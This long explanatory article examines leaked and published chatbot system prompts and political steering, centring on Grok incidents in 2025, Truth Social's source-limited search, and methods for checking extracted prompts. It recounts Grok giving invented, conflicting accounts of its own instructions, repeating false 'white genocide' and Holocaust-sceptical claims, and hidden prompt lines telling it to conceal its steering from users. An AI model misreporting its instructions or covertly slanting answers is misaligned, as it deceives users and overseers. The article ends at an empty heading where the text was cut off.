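# What leaked and published system prompts reveal about political steering of AI chatbots

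## What a system prompt is and how outsiders come to read one

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company or developer gives the model behind a chatbot, ahead of the user's messages, in every conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all have one. Companies use it to give the chatbot a name and a manner, supply the date, list the tools the model can use, and set out how the model should handle sensitive subjects, from drug doses to elections and wars. These instructions can steer a chatbot politically by shifting its stance, meaning the position its answers take on a political question, or by making it treat one side's requests better than the other's.

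Users rarely see system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and users' opinions about them, reports that most providers keep the prompts confidential and instruct their models to do the same. Outsiders therefore work from published prompts, which the company released, and leaked prompts, which became public some other way, usually because the model repeated the text to a user. Either may differ from the production prompt, the text the live product is using at a given moment.

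Much of the public record concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Grok answers people in public posts on the social network X, so anyone can collect its replies, and the company has published a good part of its prompts. Conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini are private and their prompts are unpublished, so political steering in them could easily go unnoticed. There is more evidence about Grok because Grok is more visible, which doesn't mean that other companies steer their chatbots less.

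### One political question, layer by layer

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic suspended access to two models three days after releasing them, to comply with new US export controls. The Commerce Department cited national security, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Suppose that in August a user asks Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, whether the government was right.

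The model was first trained to predict text, using a vast collection of writing that ended before June and so contained nothing about the suspension. The collection did contain a great deal about export controls and earlier quarrels between governments and technology firms, and any slant in that writing can carry over into the answer. Next came post-training, in which a company shapes a model's behaviour, values and manner, often by rewarding some answers over others. If Claude tends to lay out the cases for and against the controls and then declines to pick one, much of that habit probably comes from post-training.

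Anthropic also wrote a notice on this question for Opus 5's prompt, which Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks system prompts on his weblog, copied out on 9 August. Anthropic gives the dates of the release, the suspension and the return of access on 1 July. It tells the model to confirm these facts if asked, to treat the controls like any other current political topic, to give a fair account rather than personal opinions, and to refer people to Anthropic's own statement. Without the notice, the model might well deny that the suspension happened. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and in a chat without web search the notice is the model's only source on it.

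With search on, the product looks the subject up on the web or a platform and adds what it finds to the text the model answers from, a step called retrieval. That text now includes a newspaper's account as well as Anthropic's. Some products also add stored memory, which is notes from the user's earlier conversations, so a user who once mentioned working for an exporter could get an answer that dwells on lost sales. The user's own message comes last, and its wording can also change the reply, as with "Was the government right?" and "Why did the government panic?"

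A company can still change most of these layers after release, at very different prices.

| Layer | What the company does to change it | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Trains a new model | Months, and the largest computing bill |
| Post-training | Trains the existing model further, tests it, ships a new version | Often weeks; much cheaper than a new model |
| System prompt | Edits a text | Next to nothing; takes effect almost at once |
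| Retrieval | Changes the search tool, its ranking or its blocked sites | Modest; hours or days |
| Stored memory | Changes what the product saves and when it adds it | An ordinary software update |
| User's message | Cannot rewrite it, but can filter or refuse it | Small, once the filters exist |

Companies often edit system prompts to change how their chatbots behave. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly, as Neumann and colleagues recount. xAI's public edit log shows changes to Grok's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, several of which affected lines about political answers. Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics to the prompt of its model Claude Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't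 want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts that this was a coincidence.

### Why an instruction does not work like a rule in software

Ordinary software follows a rule because a programmer has written a branch: if the message contains this word, return that reply. A language model has no such branch for each instruction in its prompt. The product joins the system prompt, the memory notes, the retrieved pages and the user's message into one long text. From that text the model computes, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), how probable each continuation is. Write *s* for the system prompt, *c* for everything else in front of the model, and *y* for the answer, made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Then

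P(*y* | *s*, *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*, *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *s*, *c*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *s*, *c*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

An instruction in *s* can change every factor on the right. It makes some answers more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends on the model and the contents of *c*.

Nothing in the formula gives *s* priority over *c*, so training has to supply it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system instructions, which only OpenAI can give, then those of developers who build products on its models, then the user's. Last come guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can displace, so a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default,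 so the model should ignore a command hidden in a search result. Under this ranking, a political instruction from OpenAI would override a user's explicit conflicting request, unless the instruction broke a root rule.

The ranking describes what OpenAI trains for, but OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its live models do not fully conform to the Spec. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

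The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw the well-known character and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude repeated the example's wording almost exactly, but the axolotl was "blazing" across the letters where Anthropic had written "grinding". The prompt shaped the reply without fixing every word. Few political questions have a worked example to copy, so instructions probably influence those answers less tightly, and a single answer is weak evidence of their effect. Researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the responses.

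### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic has been publishing its system prompts the longest. Its researcher Amanda Askell went through Claude's prompt in public in March 2024. In August 2024, the company began posting the prompts of its consumer apps in its documentation and promised to record later changes. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) lists the first batch, which contained prompts for three models, all dated 12 July. Anthropic's archive now has a page for each model, with dated versions where the company revised a prompt after launch. Haiku 4.5, for instance, has versions from October 2025 and January 2026.

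The main gap in the archive concerns chats with web search. Anthropic states on its page *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is on. This is a serious omission for politics, because people use search to ask about current affairs. The published prompts also do not apply to the API, through which outside developers send requests to the model from their own software. Anthropic also does not publish the prompts of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and other office tasks.

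xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025. It did so after the second of two incidents that year which it blamed on unauthorised edits, and it promised regular updates. The licence lets anybody reuse the texts, so a researcher can run an old Grok prompt again. The Future of Life Institute found files there for Grok 3, for Grok 4, for the bot that replies on X, and for text that xAI inserts ahead of requests sent through its API. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, however, the latest update dated from December 2025. SpaceXAI still listed the collection on its GitHub page in August. Half a year without an edit is hard to square with a product whose prompt changed three times in one July week, and the published files had probably fallen behind the live ones. Willison, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, even called Anthropic the only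 major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, in a 2026 entry that either overlooks xAI or writes it off.

By the Future of Life Institute's 2026 count, two of nine companies publish the system prompts of their deployed models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral disclose nothing about theirs. The institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) explains that anyone who hosts a downloadable model from Meta or DeepSeek can write its prompt, but that the two companies did not disclose the prompts of their own services.

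Companies can have respectable reasons for keeping system prompts secret. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco, attributes OpenAI's secrecy to concerns about security and misuse. Neumann and colleagues add that secrecy protects proprietary methods and safeguards that users might otherwise learn to evade. Instead of publishing its prompts, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also promises further transparency when these messages significantly change behaviour. Outsiders cannot directly check the pledge while the messages stay private, which is one argument for compulsory publication.

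Companies are more open about the prompts of programming tools than those of chatbots. Mistral released its coding agent's prompts with the source code in December 2025, and the instructions for OpenAI's Codex are also public. xAI released the prompts for Grok Build in July 2026. Willison (2026) found separate prompts for its main agent and helper agents. The helper prompt includes an instruction not to reveal its contents, although the file is public. Few people ask coding agents about political topics such as immigration, so these releases add little evidence about political steering.

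### When to believe a leak

Outsiders depend mostly on leaks to read the system prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini. Models sometimes repeat their prompts in conversation, and volunteers collect the results. One public collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, has texts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. But leaks need corroboration, because language models generate plausible text and can invent a convincing system prompt.

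The easiest check is to ask for the prompt several times, because the wording should stay the same if the model is copying it and tends to change if the model is inventing it. In July 2025 OpenAI launched study mode, a tutoring feature in ChatGPT, and announced that it ran on custom system instructions. Willison tried several times to extract them, got the same wording every time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. The check is stronger when different people get the same text on different accounts, because one person's attempts can all share a flaw.

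A company's confirmation establishes that a text is genuine, but companies rarely give it, and it may not establish what kind of text it is. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5, covering the model's character and how it should treat the businesses and people it serves. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic, but it had used the text in post-training, and the model reproduced it from what it had learned. Anyone who mistook it for a system prompt would have wrongly expected Anthropic to be able to change it within hours.

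The remaining check is whether the model behaves as the leaked text suggests it should. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes obtained what looked like a hidden prompt that OpenAI places ahead of requests to GPT-5 through the API. It contained the date and a setting called "oververbosity", at 3 on a scale to 10. Willison could not reproduce the leak, so he looked for signs of the prompt in the model's answers. GPT-5 gave the correct date although he had not supplied it, and still did so when he added his own system prompt telling it to speak French. When he asked about its oververbosity, it put the level at about 3 out of 10. The term had also appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. Willison judged the text probably accurate, and that seems fair. The verbosity answer is the weakest evidence, since his question supplied the word, though not the number. This kind of check is even less reliable for political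 instructions, because even-handed answers on abortion are as consistent with balanced post-training as with a leaked line about balance.

An episode a month earlier, which Willison recorded in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, shows how a leak can mislead. An anonymous user reported that this expensive version of Grok refused to show its prompt. This was notable because Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected. Another user then got the model to output a text that appeared to be its prompt, which made the refusal look like a display fault. But Grok 4 Heavy runs searches before it answers, so it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online and repeated that. Willison concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had.

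### What each kind of text leaves out

A published prompt may be genuine but incomplete. Willison asked Claude (Fable 5.1) about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which its published prompt does not mention, and Claude described detailed rules for it. Claude attributed the rules to blocks that follow the core prompt and vary with the features in use, such as memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with an earlier example. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) used leaked tool prompts to fill in what Anthropic left out. xAI's archive has had a worse gap. In July 2025 the company blamed an incident on wording that had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand at the time, so the archive could fall behind even if the company intended it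 to be accurate.

A leaked prompt may include additions that a company withholds, but it shows only one product on one day, perhaps for one kind of user. OpenAI's scheme explicitly allows system-level rules to vary with the product and the user's age. A company may also rewrite the prompt the next day, and a leak includes no record of earlier versions.

Separate channels are a particular problem for researchers, because many political tests of chatbots use the API, which is easy to automate. Anthropic's consumer prompts do not apply there, so researchers can learn little about the effect of the Claude app's prompt by testing Claude through the API. An API request with no system prompt may still include instructions. The hidden text for GPT-5 and the passages xAI inserts for Grok both reached the model without the developer writing them. Researchers who measure from a baseline, meaning a model's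 answers under no political instruction, have to account for such text.

Even a complete and current prompt would not show how much it affects a chatbot's answers. According to Neumann and colleagues, developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do. An inflammatory line may have changed hardly any answers, and a chatbot whose prompt never mentions politics can still lean one way because of its post-training or the company's choice of search results.

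## Instructions about which sources to trust

A company can change a chatbot's political answers by telling it which sources to trust, without telling it what position to take. A chatbot with web search bases much of its answer about current affairs on the pages it retrieves. Grok 3, for example, drew on media outlets and popular X posts when people asked it about the news. The Independent reported a warning from the AI researcher Shayne Longpre that the choice of sources and the weight Grok gave each one could skew its answers.

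### How a source instruction changes an answer

A company can exclude some documents at retrieval, so the model cannot quote or consider them. Alternatively, it can let every document through and tell the model to give some of them less weight. The effect on the answer then depends on how closely the model follows that instruction.

Some products use one model call to pick the search results and another to write the answer. A company can put an instruction to ignore certain sources in either call. If the instruction is in the first, the model writing the answer never receives the rejected pages. If it is in the second, the model reads those pages and has to disregard them.

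Suppose a user asks who spreads the most misinformation on X, and the search returns five articles (all invented here):

1. A news report on researchers who counted views of false election posts and ranked Elon Musk's account first.
2. A fact-checking site's tally of false statements by Donald Trump.
3. A report on fake accounts run by a foreign government.
4. A magazine piece about anonymous accounts that earn money from made-up stories.
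5. A column defending Musk against journalists who accuse him of spreading misinformation.

With no instruction about sources, the model would probably name Musk, cite the count, add Trump and the fake accounts, and mention the columnist's objection. If the company adds a line telling the model to ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation, articles 1 and 2 drop out, and article 5 may too, since it repeats the accusation in order to rebut it. The model then writes its answer from articles 3 and 4 and blames foreign governments and anonymous profiteers. Every sentence may be accurate and have a working link, but the user cannot tell that anything is missing.

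If the company instead tells the model to assume that opinions in the media are biased, all five articles stay. The model might then write that some outlets accuse Musk, that others dispute this, and that nobody can say who is worst. Strictly, the instruction shouldn't affect article 1, because a count of views is a measurement, not an opinion. But the model has to make that distinction itself, and it may not.

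### The February 2025 instruction

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and within days users were posting answers that embarrassed its owner. Grok called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and put Trump first when someone asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty.

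On 23 February an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who writes about AI and law, posted screenshots of a line in Grok's instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, he described it as part of the prompt "that returns search results". According to eWeek, a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources on the biggest disinformation spreader on X, and Grok listed them.

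Other users noticed the instruction in Grok's "Think" mode, which displays the model's reasoning before the answer. The reasoning referred to an instruction not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its staff reproduced this once. Grok was naming Trump again by the time they published on Sunday morning. Grok's paraphrase was looser than the leaked line, which excluded sources but did not forbid naming anyone.

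The exact wording is fairly reliable, although xAI had not yet put its prompts on GitHub, so there was no published file to check. Several outlets print the same words, but they may all have relied on the same screenshots. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin acknowledged the change that day, which is better evidence. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the line and his replies, in which he defends the company without disputing the text. The date needs more care, because the Future of Life Institute puts the incident in February 2024, a year before Grok 3 existed.

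Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". By his account, xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and Musk "was not involved at any point". He also counted the episode as a success for openness because users could read the prompt. The Decoder points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident.

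Nobody outside xAI can check who wrote the line or why. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. In The Decoder's slightly different version, reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. In both versions, a line protecting the company's owner reached the public before anyone with authority at xAI stopped it.

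The instruction also worked imperfectly. Walls got Grok to say, in coarse language, that Musk and Trump had "megaphones bigger than most" and posted wild claims. One would expect this if a company filters search results without changing the model's training, since the model can still draw on what it learned earlier.

After the reversal, Nolan asked Grok the question, and it answered that Musk amplified disinformation but was not "the top dog". In April, The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said the evidence was inconclusive. Rephrasing the question did not change the answer. The Decoder suspected a deliberate change. That is plausible, but xAI had still not published any prompts, and new post-training or different search results could have had the same effect.

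### Grok's source lines since May 2025

The later instructions are easier to track because xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025. The company's prompt for the bot that answers posts on X described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Read literally, this is a mild instruction, since a model could check a newspaper's claim, find it sound and repeat it without breaking the rule.

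The same month, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream sources". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists the reply among Grok's worst of the year. The reply resembles the instruction closely enough to raise the suspicion that the instruction caused it, but no test has confirmed this. The historical evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming, and a model that treats "skeptical" as a reason to doubt whatever is widely accepted will get such questions wrong.

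xAI went further at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, the company now told Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties. It then added: "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." In May Grok only had to avoid deferring to the press, whereas now it was to start from a presumption against press opinion. xAI also told the model that there was "no need to repeat this to the user", so a reader might get an answer that discounted newspaper commentary and never learn of the discount. The same update included the line about "politically incorrect" claims that became notorious two days later.

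On 11 July xAI told the bot on X not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. (This is probably the edit dated 12 July in the public log.) Historians also prefer primary sources, and a model would often give a better answer if it read the court ruling or the budget table before the article about it. But xAI's only example of a secondary source was the mainstream press, though a popular X post about a court ruling is just as secondary. Four days later xAI returned to an earlier version of the prompt, presumably removing this wording.

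Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a similar line in its own prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI asked the model to find sources representing all parties on controversial topics and warned it about bias in subjective media views. A leaked copy labelled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) extends the warning to "media and X users". This is fairer, because the earlier wording did not cover posts on Musk's own platform.

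Two further lines from mid-July concern xAI itself. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, so the company told it not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The second line said that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" when users asked about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, explains that xAI added it because Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a viral joke that called it "MechaHitler". The instruction makes sense for surnames, but "behaviour" also covers whether xAI has steered Grok politically. Read literally, it tells Grok to disregard the journalists and researchers who had investigated that question.

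The media line was still in Grok 4.1, a version from late 2025. The extracted text in *Grok 4.1 Beta* again tells the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, but it no longer mentions X users. *Grok 4.2*, a summary of the next version's extracted prompt, includes the rule against relying on Musk's beliefs but no media line. xAI may have dropped the line, or the summary may omit it. The company's own files don't resolve this, because by mid-2026 they hadn't been updated for months. It is therefore unknown whether Grok still has such an instruction in late 2026.

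### Steering with a list of sites

On 6 August 2025, Trump Media & Technology Group, the parent company of Trump's social network Truth Social, launched Truth Search AI. It runs on technology from Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions with links to its sources. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compares Truth Search AI with Perplexity's free public site, using the same seven questions put to both at about the same time. Six were political, including what happened on 6 January 2021 and whether Trump lost the 2020 election, and one was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good.

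On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common source or the only one in all seven answers. The other links went to Fox Business, the *Washington Times* and the *Epoch Times*. The public site cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others, and shared no sources with the Truth Social version. The Verge's own test, reported in *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*, showed the same pattern, with every link going to a conservative publication. This second test is useful because Trump Media was suing Axios, which ran the first test, for defamation at the time.

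Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was a customer of its API and that the customer would have set any limit on sources. The API lets customers choose their sources, which Perplexity said had been a top request. Trump Media had mentioned no restrictions in its announcement and did not answer Axios's questions. The existence of a list of permitted sites is therefore an inference, though an open search seems unlikely to return Fox even for a film review.

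Yet in most cases the two products gave similar answers. Most of the political questions had settled factual answers that conservative outlets also report and that the model had probably learned in training. A narrow set of sources would likely matter more on a question such as whether a new tariff is working, where outlets disagree about which facts are relevant, but seven questions are too few to test this.

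A list of blocked sites gives a company firmer control than a prompt does. The search software applies the list before the model reads anything, so a user cannot argue the model into fetching a blocked page, although the model may still have learned the same information in training. The list is also less precise, because it excludes a publisher's film reviews along with its political coverage, whereas xAI's February prompt line targeted a single accusation against two men.

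The two methods also differ in how outsiders can detect them. Users could extract the February line because it was in the system prompt. A list in the search software never reaches the model, so users can't extract it by questioning the chatbot, and a company could publish its whole system prompt without revealing the list. Anyone can still count the links in the chatbot's answers. Axios needed only seven questions to find the pattern on Truth Social, but a few missing articles about Musk would be very hard to spot from Grok's citations.

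### Correcting a slant or protecting a side

Musk defends such instructions by arguing that the press is slanted and that chatbots repeat the slant. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and objected to its use of outlets such as *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. His argument has some merit. If a search returns ten articles from outlets with a similar outlook, the model can treat their agreement as independent confirmation when it isn't, especially if all ten rely on one original report. In February 2025 the Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found that Grok relied heavily on professional media. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* also found that it kept using sources Musk had disparaged, such as Reuters and Wikipedia.

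The answers that the Reuters Institute found to rely on the press were mostly accurate, though. The complaint that preceded the July changes was about a matter of fact. In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support, according to The Decoder. Musk called this parroting and promised to fix it. A company that wants to correct a slant should be able to show that its answers became more accurate, and discounting a well-supported finding because newspapers also report it would make them less accurate.

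The July line was also too narrow. xAI told Grok to presume bias in media opinion but gave no such warning about think tanks, parties or campaign groups. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This one example can't establish that the instruction caused the reply, but a model following that text would treat a newspaper columnist's opinion as biased and could accept a lobbyist's claims without question. The July line can still fairly be defended as a clumsy correction, because it named nobody, it called for sources from all parties, and xAI soon extended one version of it to X users.

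The February line has no such defence. It covered only one accusation, and only when made against two people, one of whom owned the company. The Decoder predicted that Musk might justify a purge of sources by claiming that the web was full of lies about him and Trump. Babuschkin did not make that argument and called the change "obviously not in line with our values". Because Musk was then working for the US government, Walls thought that shielding him and the president from unflattering sources might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

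## Instructions that fix the answer on one political subject

The most direct kind of political instruction tells the model what to say about one subject. The company writes the conclusion itself rather than influencing which sources the model uses. Such instructions can be harmless, like Anthropic's notice on export controls in the Opus 5 prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions another harmless one, which told an earlier Claude that Trump was president, since the model's training data ended in October 2024. They become a problem when a company uses them to make a model assert something contested or false, and the assertion can then appear in unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball.

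### Why one subject spills into others

The model reads every line of its system prompt in every exchange and has to work out which lines apply. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, doubts that it can do so reliably. He said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", because they are still predicting the next word.

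Companies can reduce the risk by stating when the instruction applies. In its published prompts for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave the result of the 2024 presidential election and told Claude not to mention it unless it was relevant. Without such a condition, a model trained to obey its operator may try to follow the instruction in any reply, even one on an unrelated subject.

Even a model that judges relevance well will produce many stray answers if the subject is rare. Suppose that a chatbot answers a million posts a day, that 100 of them concern South African farms, and that the model wrongly applies the line to 1% of the rest (all three figures are invented). Users would see about 10,000 stray answers, or 100 for each relevant post. More generally, let *q* be the share of posts on the subject, *h* the share of those in which the model applies the line, and *f* the share of other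 posts in which it does so by mistake. Then

stray answers ÷ intended answers = *f*(1 − *q*) ÷ *hq*

When *q* is tiny, *f* has to be tinier still, or most of the line's effects will be mistakes.

### Grok on 14 May 2025

The false "white genocide" claim holds that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of a campaign of extermination. Attacks on farms happen, but the South African government says white farmers face no more crime than other people, and a court there rejected the genocide claim in February 2025. Musk, who was born in South Africa, and Trump had both promoted the claim. On 12 May, the United States admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees. The next day, Musk shared a video of crosses said to represent murdered white farmers, according to a *New York Times* article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*.

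According to xAI, somebody changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time (6:15 a.m. Eastern) on Wednesday 14 May. xAI wrote "PST", but California was on summer time, so the change may have come an hour later. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that users noticed the odd replies that afternoon. According to Dupré's *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide"*, Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the *New York Times*, drew attention to the replies on X, and Gizmodo published the first report.

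When a baseball podcast asked for Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then brought up South African farm attacks, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* Another user posted a photo of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Grok couldn't say, but told the user that distrust of "mainstream denials" about targeted violence was warranted, as Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reports. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a picture from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and also got an answer about white genocide. She concluded in Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025) that someone had deliberately set up the response but made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

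Messages like Golbeck's are probably the most vulnerable, since "is this true?" gives the model very little information and the system prompt may contain the only definite claim it has. But the request for Henderson's statistics was clear, so vagueness can't explain every case. When users complained that Grok had gone off topic, it apologised and then did it again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A complaint becomes part of the conversation but doesn't change the system prompt, which is still there when the model writes its next reply.

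Grok's replies varied more in stance than in subject. The Henderson reply told the podcast at the end that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide, whereas the landscape reply leaned towards Musk's view and named him. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok said it had instructions to accept white genocide as real, then began its next sentence with "Yet". The change got Grok to bring up South Africa, but was less successful at overriding what the model had learned about the country in training.

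Most of the replies had been deleted by Wednesday afternoon, according to The Daily Beast, which also reports that NBC News had counted more than 20 of them. On Thursday BuzzFeed's *People Are Sharing Disturbing Screenshots Of Grok AI* (2025) identified one that was still online, in an answer about beginners who buy too much equipment for a hobby. BuzzFeed asked X and xAI about the deletions and got no response. Removing false claims from public view is reasonable, but it also destroyed the best record of how many answers the change had affected and when they began. The start date matters because Axios mentioned screenshots from "the past few days", which it could not verify, and a genuine one from Tuesday would contradict xAI's account.

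By Thursday morning, Grok's replies to CNBC stated that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. At 11:08 a.m. Eastern time, Fortune (2025) reported that the problem appeared to be over. The change was therefore live for at most about 29 hours, and probably much less, since Platformer and 404 Media both reported that the outburst ended within a few hours of its discovery. xAI made its first public statement on Thursday evening, after ignoring reporters for more than a day.

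### Working out what had changed

Until that statement, outsiders had to infer the cause from Grok's behaviour. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media he suspected the cause was text placed ahead of users' messages. He reasoned that if xAI had carefully altered the model itself, the change would have affected only responses to relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

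His point about time is the stronger of the two. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told the same outlet that altering a model can also make it return to one subject repeatedly. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and that version brought the bridge into love stories and advice on how to spend $10. Riedl also considered a botched round of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, which can teach a model to overuse a new pattern. Both would explain why the subject came up in unrelated answers, but neither fits as well with an episode that began and ended within a day or so.

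Grok's own explanations that week conflicted, so at least one was invented. According to Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, Grok's reply to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made up this text. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) reports an entirely different explanation from Grok, that a fine-tuning update had put too much weight on a popular topic. Some of Grok's replies to CNBC also cited news coverage of the incident, so they partly repeated journalists' guesses.

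If Tufekci's text is genuine, Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations because it was instructed to. But a milder instruction might have been enough. According to The Conversation's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, independent researchers produced similar replies by telling a model always to treat the claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Their text did not tell the model to raise the subject in unrelated conversations, but it did tell the model to cite something without saying when, and a model can take that as applying to any reply. The article doesn't say how often this worked, so it shows only that such an instruction can make a model raise the subject in unrelated conversations.

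Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that the instruction was never in Grok's main prompt. Several of Grok's replies referred to a "Post Analysis", which he took to be notes from a separate model that searches X and the web before Grok answers. Landymore quotes him as arguing that if someone had given the instruction to that model, a user who extracted Grok's system prompt would not find it. xAI later said the change was made to the "response bot's prompt", which counts against Fraser's theory, although the phrase is loose enough that it might also cover the separate model's instructions.

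### The dispute over the Holocaust reply

Grok expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll on Thursday 15 May, apparently after its replies about South Africa had stopped. It cited historical records for the accepted figure, then added that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", according to The Independent (2025). It also condemned the genocide.

Sources conflict on whether Grok's sceptical reply about the Holocaust came from the same change. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a Grok post attributing it to "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14". Futurism quotes another reply denying any scepticism at all. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI itself attributed the reply to the unauthorised edit. But The Decoder wrote on 19 May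 that xAI had not clarified the matter, and xAI's statement of 15 May does not mention the Holocaust. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that some writers mistook Grok's posts for statements by xAI.

A shared cause is still possible. The Decoder suggested that the edit had included a general order to distrust "mainstream narratives", which Grok then applied to the Holocaust, but the evidence for this order came from Grok. The timing also counts against a shared cause, unless xAI's fix reached some answers later than others. The "extremely skeptical" line in xAI's approved prompt could also have produced the Holocaust reply without any unauthorized edit. In that case, stricter review would not have prevented the reply, because xAI had already reviewed and accepted the wording. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

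### Two cases from 2024

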